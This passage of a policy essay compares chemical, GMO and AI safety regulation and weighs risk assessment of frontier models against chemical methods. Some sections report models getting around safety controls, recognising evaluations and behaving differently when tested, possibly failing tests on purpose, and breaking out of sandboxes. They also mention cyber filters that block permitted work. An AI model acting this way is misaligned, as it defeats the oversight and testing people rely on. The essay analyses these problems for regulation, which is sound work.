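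Most work with GMOs never reaches this stage. Australia also lists exempt and low-risk dealings that researchers can carry out in contained laboratories without an individual licence. Universities and companies set up institutional biosafety committees to review the low-risk work, and the Regulator oversees these committees. Each committee needs a range of expertise and at least one member from outside the organisation. Yusoff counts 944 applications in the two main licensing streams since 2001, compared with just under 15,000 approvals for low-risk dealings. There were 231 committees in 2025, and the Regulator has never had to prosecute one.

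### When the test results are false

The test results usually come from the company or from a laboratory it pays, whoever writes the assessment. In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a firm near Chicago, did more than a third of all toxicology testing in the United States. In 1976 an FDA pathologist found implausibly tidy results in one of its rat studies. Investigators then discovered that staff had invented data and replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. American regulators rejected roughly seven in ten of the studies they audited, and a court convicted three former executives in 1983.

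For years, government reviewers had accepted these studies as evidence that pesticides and medicines were safe. A reviewer who sees only the final report has little chance of noticing that the study's records list the same rat as dying twice.

The FDA responded by publishing rules on Good Laboratory Practice in 1978, and the EPA and other countries adopted similar ones. A laboratory has to write down its protocol before a study starts and put one named scientist in charge. It must record exactly which batch of the substance it tested, keep the raw data and let inspectors see them. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, checks that the staff followed the protocol. A study can follow all these rules and still be useless, but inventing results is much harder when the laboratory must keep records for every animal.

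Good Laboratory Practice does less to stop a company from withholding honest studies with unfavourable results. A company could commission five tests and submit the two that went well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tries to address this by requiring both companies and laboratories to notify ECHA of safety studies commissioned to meet chemical law. Regulators can then ask for a study that was notified but not submitted. The duty starts in late 2027, 22 months after the regulation entered into force. Member states must set penalties for failing to notify a study, but that failure won't keep a chemical off the market. Under the EU's food law, which has a similar register, it does have consequences for the application itself.

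### What AI developers hand over

AI developers usually publish a system card with a major model. The card describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran, the weaknesses it found and the safeguards it added. The developer chooses most of the tests, runs them, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. System cards can be very informative, and some include findings that embarrass the company, but until recently the developer could decide not to write one. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

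California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers that sign it and have models with systemic risk send a report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, with their risk assessment, safeguards and reasons for thinking the release acceptable. The code also calls for independent evaluators in many cases.

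The AI Office does not license models, but it can demand information, run its own evaluations and, if necessary, order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This is therefore closest to REACH, under which the company writes the file and the authority reads some of it later.

| System | Who writes the safety assessment | What happens if the authority does not answer |
|---|---|---|
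| REACH | The company | Production may start after three weeks |
| TSCA before 2016 | The EPA, from whatever data exist | Production may start after 90 days |
| TSCA since 2016 | The EPA | The company waits |
| Australian gene technology law | The Regulator | The company waits |
| EU code of practice for AI | The developer | The developer may release the model |

REACH's record gives reason to worry about relying on model reports. Chemical companies had a detailed list of required tests, with standard methods that laboratories had used for decades, yet most of the files that ECHA selected for checking had gaps. AI developers have fewer agreed tests and more freedom to decide what counts as adequate. But there are far fewer AI developers than chemical companies, so the AI Office could read every model report carefully, whereas ECHA has to choose among tens of thousands of registrations.

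A late check is a bigger problem for open weights than for hosted models, because an order to withdraw the weights can't remove the copies people already have. REACH's three-week rule would therefore suit open weights poorly. The Australian default, under which nothing may go ahead until the Regulator has decided, makes more sense for a release that nobody can reverse.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

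Illinois's SB 315 uses audits so that someone other than the developer examines the developer's safety work. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. An embedded evaluator could examine experiments in progress and models that the company uses only internally, which someone reading system cards cannot do.

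Industrial Bio-Test was also an outside laboratory, but it was not independent, because it depended on fees from the firms whose products it tested. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues raise the same concern about AI audits in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warning that outside audits depend on an independent auditor and accurate work, and that both are notoriously difficult to secure. They also thought that no American agency was well placed to carry out the audits itself, though they were writing before most of today's AI laws existed.

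An auditor's independence therefore depends largely on who chooses them, who pays them and who sees their findings first. If the developer does all three, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved list and collect the fee from the developer. Embedded evaluators have a similar problem, and a pledge of access doesn't give them the power to delay a release. By contrast, an American meat inspector works inside the slaughterhouse every day and can stop the production line.

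AI evaluation could borrow most of Good Laboratory Practice without waiting for agreement on which tests are best. An evaluator would write the protocol in advance, keep complete logs and let somebody outside the team check them. The rule about identifying the batch would be especially useful, because developers often test several versions of a model during training and the one they release may not be the one in the results. The evaluator could record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights, which would show whether the released files match the tested ones. For a hosted system, the record would also have to cover filters, instructions and tools, because changing these can change the system's behavior.

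The EU's register of chemical studies would transfer to AI almost as easily. A developer that had to notify a regulator before each major safety evaluation could not quietly drop one that went badly. Engineers run small tests on models all day, and notifying the regulator of each one would be impractical. The duty would therefore have to cover only evaluations that the developer intends to rely on or commissions from outsiders, and developers would argue about which evaluations qualify.

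Unlike laboratory rats, AI models may have seen a published test during training, and developers have reported that some models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. An honest laboratory with perfect records can therefore still get a misleading result, a problem Good Laboratory Practice was not designed to solve.

### Should Australia license AI as it licenses genes?

Yusoff thinks Australia should model its AI law on its own Gene Technology Act rather than on the EU AI Act. He objects mainly that the European law relies too much on providers to assess the risks of their own high-risk systems. Providers have an interest in a favourable answer, and they know less than an independent body would about the people who may be harmed. Outside bodies check some systems, such as AI in medical devices, but he cites doubts about whether those bodies have the right expertise.

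He also finds the EU's risk categories arbitrary. A tool that takes notes for a doctor may count as minimal risk, even though it can add a made-up symptom to the patient's record, which the next doctor relies on to choose a treatment. An app that estimates fertility from body temperature can change category depending on whether its maker sells it for conception or contraception. Under the gene law, by contrast, the Regulator stays involved even with low-risk work and can revise the lists as it gains experience.

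This is a good criticism of self-assessment, at least in medicine. Yusoff's case concerns AI in health care, where most products have a stated purpose. Hospitals already have ethics committees, clinical records and people whose job is to report accidents, so adding a committee for AI would be a fairly small step.

A broader version of the proposal could cover too many models to license. The Regulator handles about 40 licence applications a year. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosts more than two million models, most of them modified versions of others. A law that closely followed Australian gene law would cover these modified versions too, because the Australian law covers a GMO's offspring.

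Yusoff notes that around 650 AI companies have their headquarters in Australia, and that an AI law covering the whole economy would produce far more work than the gene scheme, which investigated 66 reports of suspected non-compliance in 2023–24. He proposes regulating AI sector by sector and leaving much of the work to internal AI safety bodies, in hospitals for example, modelled on the biosafety committees. He also points out that the gene scheme's rules can be loosened with experience. A 2011 reform moved many clinical trials of modified cell therapies from licensing to committee review, and experts credit this change with attracting trials to Australia.

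Review by a biosafety committee works for hospitals, but much less well for somebody who downloads a model at home, because the committee depends on an accredited institution with a laboratory that inspectors can visit. Licensing could still work for the leading developers, which together probably release a few dozen major models a year, close to the number of applications the Australian Regulator already handles. A regulator could license those models and leave most other releases to exemptions and committees, much as Australia does with GMOs.

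Keeping up with the speed of AI development would be harder. The Regulator has up to 255 working days, about a year, to decide on a commercial release of a GM crop, and an AI developer may have replaced its model twice by then. A modified canola plant also stays much the same after approval, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change it every few weeks. The law would have to specify which changes need a new licence. If every change needed one, providers would delay safety fixes as well as other updates.

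The rule against weighing benefits would also be hard to apply to AI. A model that finds flaws in software helps criminals break into computers, but it also helps the owners fix the flaws first. A regulator allowed to consider only risks would have to decide whether those fixes are a benefit, which it must ignore, or a reduction in risk, which it can count. The two are usually easier to tell apart for a herbicide-tolerant crop. Yusoff accepts that his approach would probably slow innovation and the uptake of AI, and thinks this is acceptable if protecting people comes first. The Australian government took a different approach in December 2025, when it dropped its plan for mandatory AI guardrails and said it would rely mainly on existing laws.

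### Registration and shared tests

Dodds made a more modest proposal in 2020, limited to well-defined applications such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles. Companies would register each system with a standard set of documents, test it by agreed protocols and show that it met agreed safety standards. They would share data and the cost of testing, perhaps through a data trust, an independent body that manages data on behalf of others. After some years, other companies might be allowed to use the trained models, much as they can make a medicine once its patent expires.

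Dodds took part of this from American pesticide law. A company that pays for safety studies gets exclusive use of them for a period, after which a competitor may rely on them if it pays compensation. If the two can't agree on the amount, they go to arbitration. Without a rule like this, every company would do better to let a rival pay for the tests.

The main difficulty is that AI companies, unlike chemical companies, don't sell the same product. Benzene from two factories is the same apart from impurities, so the manufacturers can share test results. Two facial recognition systems may differ in every weight, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the other. Their makers could share the photographs and the scoring method, but each would still have to run the test. Dodds acknowledges that only a few uses of AI may have similar enough data needs for sharing to work, and that a shared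 collection might encourage companies to gather personal data they should not have.

Open-weight models suit the REACH method better than Dodds's own examples do. If a thousand companies build products on the same downloaded weights, those weights are the equivalent of a shared substance. The developer could act as lead registrant and test the weights once. Each company would then add a short file on its own use and any changes it had made. A company that had retrained the model heavily would have to test it again, since the old results might no longer hold.

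ChemLinked reports that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checked 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out of joint submissions and found nearly all of them non-compliant. The sample was small, and ECHA was looking for files with gaps. Still, where a law encourages shared testing, regulators should probably begin by checking the companies that opt out.

### Who can afford a dossier

Safety files cost roughly the same whether a company expects to sell a little or a lot, so they burden small firms most. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing and similar proposals could strengthen the companies that already dominate AI, even if the rules also serve a legitimate purpose. Some of those companies have asked for licensing, which adds to the concern.

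GM crops are the usual evidence for this worry. *Compliance costs for regulatory approval of new biotech crops* (Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford, 2007) puts the regulatory cost of one insect-resistant or herbicide-tolerant maize at roughly $6 million to $15 million. A 2011 survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall for CropLife International, an industry body, gave a regulatory cost of about $35 million, out of a total of $136 million from discovery to market. A seed company can recover such sums on maize or soya, which farmers plant over enormous areas, but not on lettuce. So companies have concentrated on a few big crops, and after a wave of mergers four companies sell more than half of the world's commercial seed.

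It is much less clear that regulation caused the mergers. Patents, the cost of research and the advantages of a large sales network also encourage companies to merge, and three-quarters of the cost in the 2011 survey was unrelated to regulation. Public researchers have also won American approval for GM crops. In the 1990s, scientists at Cornell University and the University of Hawaii did so for a papaya that resists ringspot virus, which was then destroying Hawaii's papaya farms. But GM crops from public researchers have been rare, and the dossier is probably one reason.

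How far this carries over to AI depends on who has to write the dossier. A $15 million dossier would add 3% to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train. That is unlikely to decide who can compete at the frontier, since the price of computing already excludes nearly everybody. For a start-up that adapts an open model for $50,000, the same dossier would cost 300 times as much as the product. Lawmakers can avoid most of this damage by placing the heavy duties on the original developer, asking little of those who build on its work, and requiring more data as use grows, as REACH does with tonnage. This would still leave the gap for people who strip out safeguards.

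Delay may harm small companies more than fees do. A large chemical company that has to wait 512 days for the EPA can sell hundreds of other products in the meantime, while a start-up with one product has to pay its staff throughout the wait before it can earn anything. A government can waive a small company's fee or pay for its tests, but neither helps much if there are too few officials to read the results.

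## How risk is estimated: hazard, exposure and comparison with a familiar product

Regulators usually have to decide on a product before anyone has seen it cause harm, so they estimate the risk from tests, forecasts of use and experience with similar products. Chemical regulators do much of this by arithmetic, while GMO regulators rely more on comparison with a familiar product and on written reasoning about how harm could happen.

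### Four steps for a solvent

Chemical risk assessment has four steps. Hazard identification establishes what kinds of harm a substance can cause, and dose-response assessment establishes how much of it causes that harm. Exposure assessment estimates how much will reach people or the environment. Risk characterisation then compares the expected exposure with the harmful amount.

Suppose the company that makes 15 tonnes of solvent a year has a customer beside a river. Laboratories identify the hazard to river life with standard tests, such as the 96-hour fish test in reachonline.eu's *Classification criteria for substances*. The fish test measures the LC50, the concentration that kills half the fish in that time. At 15 tonnes a year, REACH also requires short-term tests on water fleas and algae. Say the fish are the most sensitive of the three, with an LC50 of 2 milligrams per litre.

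A concentration that kills half the fish in four days is plainly too high for a river. The assessor therefore divides it by a safety margin, called an assessment factor. The result is the predicted no-effect concentration (PNEC), below which the assessor expects no harm even to species that nobody tested:

PNEC = lowest effect value / assessment factor

With short-term results for three species from different levels of the food chain, the usual factor is 1,000, so

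PNEC = 2 mg/L / 1,000 = 0.002 mg/L = 2 µg/L.

For exposure, the assessor estimates the predicted environmental concentration (PEC). Say the customer uses 50 kilograms of solvent a day and washes 100 grams of it down the drain. The sewage works removes 90% and releases the other 10 grams in two million litres of treated water, which makes 5 µg/L. The river dilutes this tenfold, to 0.5 µg/L. Then

risk quotient = PEC / PNEC = 0.5 / 2 = 0.25.

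A quotient below 1 counts as acceptable. If it is above 1, the company has to run better tests or cut its emissions, then calculate again. A flow chart in ECHA's *Chapter R.10* shows the company repeating these steps until it has the risk under control.

The quotient isn't a probability, so 0.25 does not mean a one-in-four chance of dead fish. The factor of 1,000 is a convention and was not measured for this river. But an outsider can see every number in the calculation and dispute any of them.

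The assessment factor also gives companies a reason to test their chemicals. According to ECHA's *Appendix R10-2* (2012), the sparser the data, the higher the factor. EcoShape's *PEC PNEC approach* (2020) gives a range from 10 to 10,000 for seawater, where the factors are about ten times those for fresh water. If the solvent company paid for long-term tests on three freshwater species, its factor would drop from 1,000 to 10. If the lowest no-effect concentration in those tests were 0.1 mg/L, the PNEC would rise to 10 µg/L, and the customer could discharge five times as much.

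### When the hazard alone decides

The solvent calculation is risk-based, because a hazardous substance can pass if little enough of it escapes. EU pesticide law is partly hazard-based. It generally bars active ingredients that are classified as known or presumed to cause cancer or harm reproduction, or that disrupt hormones, unless exposure in realistic use is negligible. That exception doesn't apply to ingredients that damage inherited genes. Separate cut-offs cover substances that persist and build up in living things. In 2020 the EU refused to renew approval of mancozeb, a fungicide widely used on potatoes, partly because experts had concluded that it could harm unborn children and disrupt hormones.

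Critics complain that hazard-based rules ban products whose actual risk is tiny, and that farmers may switch to something worse. Supporters answer that exposure estimates assume gloves, correct doses and calm weather, which farms don't always have. Both are right some of the time, and a hazard-based rule is most attractive when nobody trusts the exposure estimate.

In 2015 two agencies disagreed about whether glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, is likely to cause cancer, and the distinction between hazard and risk can't fully explain why. In March the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. The usual explanation is that IARC assesses hazard and EFSA assesses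 risk. IARC does assess only hazard, and its "probable" group also includes red meat, but EFSA's conclusion on cancer was about hazard too.

IARC assessed glyphosate using published studies and public reports, whereas EFSA also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had commissioned. IARC considered both pure glyphosate and the weedkillers farmers buy, which contain ingredients that help glyphosate get into leaves. EFSA's conclusion covered glyphosate itself, because national authorities assess the finished products in the EU. The two agencies also disagreed about how to interpret tumours in some of the same mouse studies.

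Charles Benbrook, an American agricultural economist, found a similar split in 2019 when he compared how IARC and the EPA had assessed genetic damage from glyphosate. About 70% of the published tests that IARC relied on were positive, compared with about 1% of the unpublished company tests on which the EPA mostly relied. Benbrook had been an expert witness for cancer patients suing the manufacturer. The gap shows that the choice of studies can determine the conclusion before any risk is calculated. It doesn't show which agency was right, since journals may favour positive results just as companies favour negative ones. In 2023 the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years.

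### Pathways and comparators for GMOs

A maize plant reproduces, so the amount that a company releases is a poor guide to how much there will be later, and "harm" might mean anything from an allergic reaction to a new weed. GMO assessors therefore can't calculate a predicted no-effect concentration (PNEC) for it. Instead, they write out a pathway to harm, a chain of events that would all have to happen before the plant damaged something people want to protect. If one of those events can't happen, they can dismiss that pathway.

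The monarch butterfly is the best-known case. In 1999 scientists at Cornell University dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from maize engineered to make its own insecticide, and fed the leaves to monarch caterpillars. After four days 44% of them were dead, while all the caterpillars on clean leaves had survived. The experiment showed that the pollen could kill caterpillars. For the maize to reduce the monarch population, enough pollen would also have to land on milkweed while caterpillars were feeding, across much of their range.

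American and Canadian researchers spent the next two years measuring those other links. They found that pollen from the main commercial varieties had no acute toxic effect at the densities found in fields, and that only some monarchs fed near maize while it shed pollen. One variety had far more toxic pollen, but few farmers grew it and it was being phased out. The researchers concluded in 2001 that the effect on the monarch population was negligible.

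The other main tool is the comparator, the familiar product against which assessors judge the new one. In the EU, a developer normally grows its GM crop beside a conventional counterpart at eight or more sites and measures nutrients, natural toxins and growth in both. The assessors then concentrate on the differences. This means nobody has to prove that ordinary food is safe, which would be difficult for foods like the potato that contain a natural poison.

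In 1993 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, named this approach "substantial equivalence". If a new food was substantially equivalent to an existing one, regulators could treat it the same way. Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer attacked the idea as pseudo-scientific in *Nature* in 1999. They objected that nobody had defined how much a new food could differ and still count as equivalent, and that a similar chemical composition doesn't rule out toxic effects. They also pointed out that the herbicide-tolerant soya tested for equivalence had been grown without the herbicide that farmers would spray on it.

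Defenders of the comparison replied that it was only a starting point for deciding what to investigate. This is fair as long as assessors then investigate. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil nut gene into soya to improve its protein. A comparison of nutrients would have shown the improvement but not the risk to people allergic to Brazil nuts. The company had the protein tested on blood from allergic patients, found that it reacted, and dropped the product.

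### A frontier model in four steps

The vocabulary of chemical safety carries over to AI fairly easily. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk much as chemical regulators do and calls a hazard a "risk source". The steps of chemical risk assessment are harder to apply to AI.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was for vetted users, with looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. The two have identical weights, so in the terms used for chemicals they are one hazard with two levels of exposure, like a drain cleaner that can be kept in a locked cupboard or left on the kitchen floor.

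Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes many capability tests, which correspond to hazard identification. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic mostly tested an earlier version trained without the usual refusals, which is sensible for a test of hazard. On a virology test with images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Specialists also worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated how much it had helped, from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

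Anthropic compared these results with two capability thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use a known weapon of catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 and treated it as if it had, as a precaution. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

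Exposure control consists of filters that block dangerous requests as they arrive, checks on who gets looser restrictions, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the weights. Exposure also depends on how often people use the model. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that the model got around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. At that rate, ten million outputs could still include up to a thousand such cases.

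| Step | Solvent | Claude Mythos 5.1, for known biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Half the fish die at 2 mg/L | May significantly help people with basic training |
| Dose-response | No effect expected below 2 µg/L | No equivalent |
| Exposure | 0.5 µg/L expected in the river | Limited by filters, vetting and security |
| Risk characterisation | Quotient of 0.25, against a limit of 1 | "Low, but still not negligible" |

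In the last row, the AI developer relies on a judgement where a chemist would use a number. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, complains about this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his post on the next version, which Anthropic released in November. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants to know what result would have put it over. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". Gipiškis and colleagues are more forgiving. They point out that deciding what risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement, and that mature industries have standards that settle the question, while general-purpose AI doesn't yet have one.

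Even where Anthropic has a numerical threshold, it lacks a settled margin for uncertainty. One of its thresholds is met if AI has doubled the pace of the company's own AI progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not done so. Mowshowitz objects that the point estimate was 1.88, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28, which does not rule out a doubling. By his account, Anthropic acknowledged a day after the release that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. An assessment factor is meant for this situation. A margin of only 10% would have lowered the threshold to 1.8, below the point estimate.

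AI developers sometimes add a safety margin without quantifying it. One example is treating a model as if it had reached CB-1 when it is unclear whether it has. Anthropic also set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters to block some harmless requests while it worked to make the filters more reliable.

### Should capability alone block a release?

OpenAI's thresholds are also based on hazard. OpenAI rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. GPT-6 Astra reached this level in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company strengthened its protections in response. OpenAI then released the model. A cut-off like the EU's for pesticides would have barred the release unless OpenAI could show that exposure was negligible.

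The risk-based approach is defensible for a hosted model because the provider can tighten its filters if they prove too weak, but tighter filters can also hinder legitimate work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2, took control of a target in 53.5% of attempts in an internal test on browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened its restrictions and conceded that the new model was less useful even for permitted security work.

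The case for a cut-off is much stronger for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals out of their copies. An exposure estimate that assumes working safeguards would be wrong from release. A regulator could reasonably judge an open-weight model almost entirely by what it can do without safeguards, while allowing a hosted model with the same abilities.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

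The AI equivalent of the comparator is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this measure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were responding to studies that showed open-weight models could give dangerous information, but not whether a search engine would have given the same information. Their method is to identify a specific threat, establish how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and then assess how much risk the models add. The paper found that most research on misuse had skipped some of these steps. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration adopted the same test and advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them for now.

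Comparing a model with a baseline is better than counting every alarming answer as a new danger. Its weakness is that the baseline includes the previous release. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, and a regulator accepts any increase of 10% or less, the risk more than doubles after eight releases (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14), although the regulator accepted each one.

Anthropic's assessments in 2026 show how such a chain of comparisons can form. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. In early September, the company found modest gains in biology for Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. Each comparison may well be accurate, but Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic will dismiss one small change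 after another and keep repeating an old argument after it has stopped being true.

Anthropic has some protection against this, because CB-1 and CB-2 refer to human abilities, which don't rise with each release. But a fixed threshold only helps if the company knows roughly where a model stands relative to it. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also include updates to two thresholds, one of them for new biological and chemical weapons.

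GMO assessors largely avoid the problem of a shifting baseline by keeping the comparator fixed. When a company develops a new GM maize from an earlier one, it normally still has to compare the new maize with conventional maize. The AI equivalent would be to compare each new model with a permanent baseline, such as what a novice can do with a library and a search engine, or with the models of 2023.

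Advocates of marginal risk could answer that a fixed baseline doesn't show whether blocking a release would achieve anything. They would be right, because refusing a model does little good if criminals can already download an equally capable one. Regulators therefore need the moving baseline to decide about a single release, and the fixed one to see how much the danger has grown and so whether to spend more on defences. The fixed baseline would also show how much difference one careless developer can make, since an open-weight release permanently raises the moving baseline for everybody.

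### Where the chemical method breaks down

The most obvious difference is that AI models lack a dose-response curve. More solvent in a river generally kills more fish, so a chemist can test high concentrations and estimate the effects of low ones. With an AI model, it isn't clear what the dose would be. One good answer to a would-be attacker might greatly increase the risk of an attack, while a million homework questions don't increase it at all. An assessor therefore can't find a safe level and divide it by 1,000 to add a safety margin.

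AI also has no standard test subject, like the laboratory fish, on which anyone can repeat a test. Expert panels are small, and their members can disagree about nearly everything, as the chemists did when they scored Mythos 5.1. Automated tests become less informative as models improve. Anthropic classed the result of a test on running covert influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the test was too easy to distinguish between strong models. It also plans to drop a test of designing DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a real laboratory.

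Animal tests of chemicals have problems too. *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* (Stoykova, 2025) cites an analysis of 2,366 drugs which found that animal tests predicted toxicity in humans barely better than chance. It also cites a study showing that common animal tests can give different results when repeated. That study put the chance of getting the same result again at 78% to 96%, still much better than anyone could claim for most AI tests. Chemists at least know roughly how unreliable their tests are, and the assessment factor allows for some of the error.

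A solvent spreads through a river without anyone trying to concentrate it, whereas people try to get around an AI model's safeguards and share the methods that work. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards, which is more reassuring about the methods its testers tried than about those developed later. Infobae reports that in early tests GPT-6.2 resisted such attempts less well than GPT-6 Astra, after which OpenAI adjusted its limits.

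The tested product also changes after the test. A user can connect a model to new tools or train it further, as with the stranger's copy that no longer refuses requests. In the biology exercises for Mythos 5.2, some teams lost time to problems with the surrounding software, so the same weights might do better once those problems are fixed. The disputes over glyphosate and soya arose in a similar way, because assessors had tested the pure ingredient or the unsprayed bean, which was not what farmers used. For AI, the remedy is to test the model with the best tools available and repeat the tests when the tools improve. A regulator can require this for a hosted model, but later tests of open weights can only measure how dangerous the existing copies have become.

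### Models that recognise a test

Being in a laboratory does not make a chemical less toxic, but AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and the latest measurements suggest that this affects what they do.

Anthropic runs automated audits, in which its models face invented situations that might tempt them to misbehave. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity then looks for signs that the model treated the situation as a test, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the recognition appears to have influenced a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of audit transcripts that reached this score:

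| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from artificial scenarios, so they don't mean that Mythos 5.2 thinks it is being tested in 43% of ordinary conversations. The choice this belief influenced may also have been trivial. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognizing a test changed the model's behavior. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to discount the good results slightly or disregard them.

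Evaluators who look only at what a model writes can miss that it recognizes a test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, yet could often tell them from real use without saying so. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected a test, and that Anthropic accepts this makes its behavior in real settings harder to predict. Infobae also reports more signs of test recognition in another company's model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

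A model that recognises it is being tested can distort some results more easily than others. If it solves a hard virology problem, it has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. It could fail on purpose, which would make the hazard look smaller, but Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of this. A test of whether a model will deceive its users or escape its restrictions is much easier to distort, because a model that recognises the test can behave well during it. OpenAI acknowledged a related limit in September, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

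### Can pathways replace the missing curve?

Much of this would be familiar to a GMO assessor. GMO regulators have approved crops for decades without a dose-response curve for the whole plant. They write down the pathways to harm and look for a step that is unlikely to happen. AI developers can do the same, and some already do. Anthropic organises its Risk Report around threat models, specific pathways and numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards.

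The reply works well for harms that require physical steps. Somebody who wants a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill after getting an answer from the model. Assessors can study each of these requirements separately, and governments can make some of them harder to meet, for example by requiring companies that sell DNA to screen their orders.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. The monarch researchers could settle their question because they could measure how much pollen fell on the leaves and how much a caterpillar could safely eat, so even their pathway to harm included a dose-response test. Attackers also look for another route when one is closed, a problem that has no equivalent in the pollen case. And assessors have long experience of what maize can do, whereas nobody can list everything that people might attempt with a general-purpose model. Anthropic's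 case therefore has to include a claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, which is probably the hardest of its claims to test.

Pathway reasoning is least convincing when the feared harm comes from the model itself. The argument then relies on several safeguards, each meant to hold if another fails, such as the model's good intentions, its limited ability to hide what it does, and monitoring that would catch it. Much of the evidence for the first two comes from observing the model in tests. If the model recognises those tests, the results may overstate both safeguards at once.

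## Acting before the evidence is complete: the precautionary principle

A regulator who can't estimate a risk well still has to decide what to do about it. Refusing every product with an unanswered question would block nearly all of them, but waiting for proof of harm means someone has to be harmed first. The precautionary principle is meant for this situation. The mildest version is that a lack of scientific certainty about serious harm does not by itself justify inaction. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The European Parliament's research service found no universally accepted definition (EPRS, 2015), so people who argue about the principle often have different rules in mind.

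### Four versions

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed on at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not treat a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". They can still decline to act for other reasons, such as expense.

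In 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger version of the principle. Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, on the grounds that existing policies gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them.

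The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure. Scientists first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate it as fully as they can. If the risk is still uncertain, politicians decide whether society should accept it. They may choose a ban, a research project or no action. The Commission wanted to prevent governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism, so it required measures to be proportionate, consistent with similar ones and open to review as the science develops.

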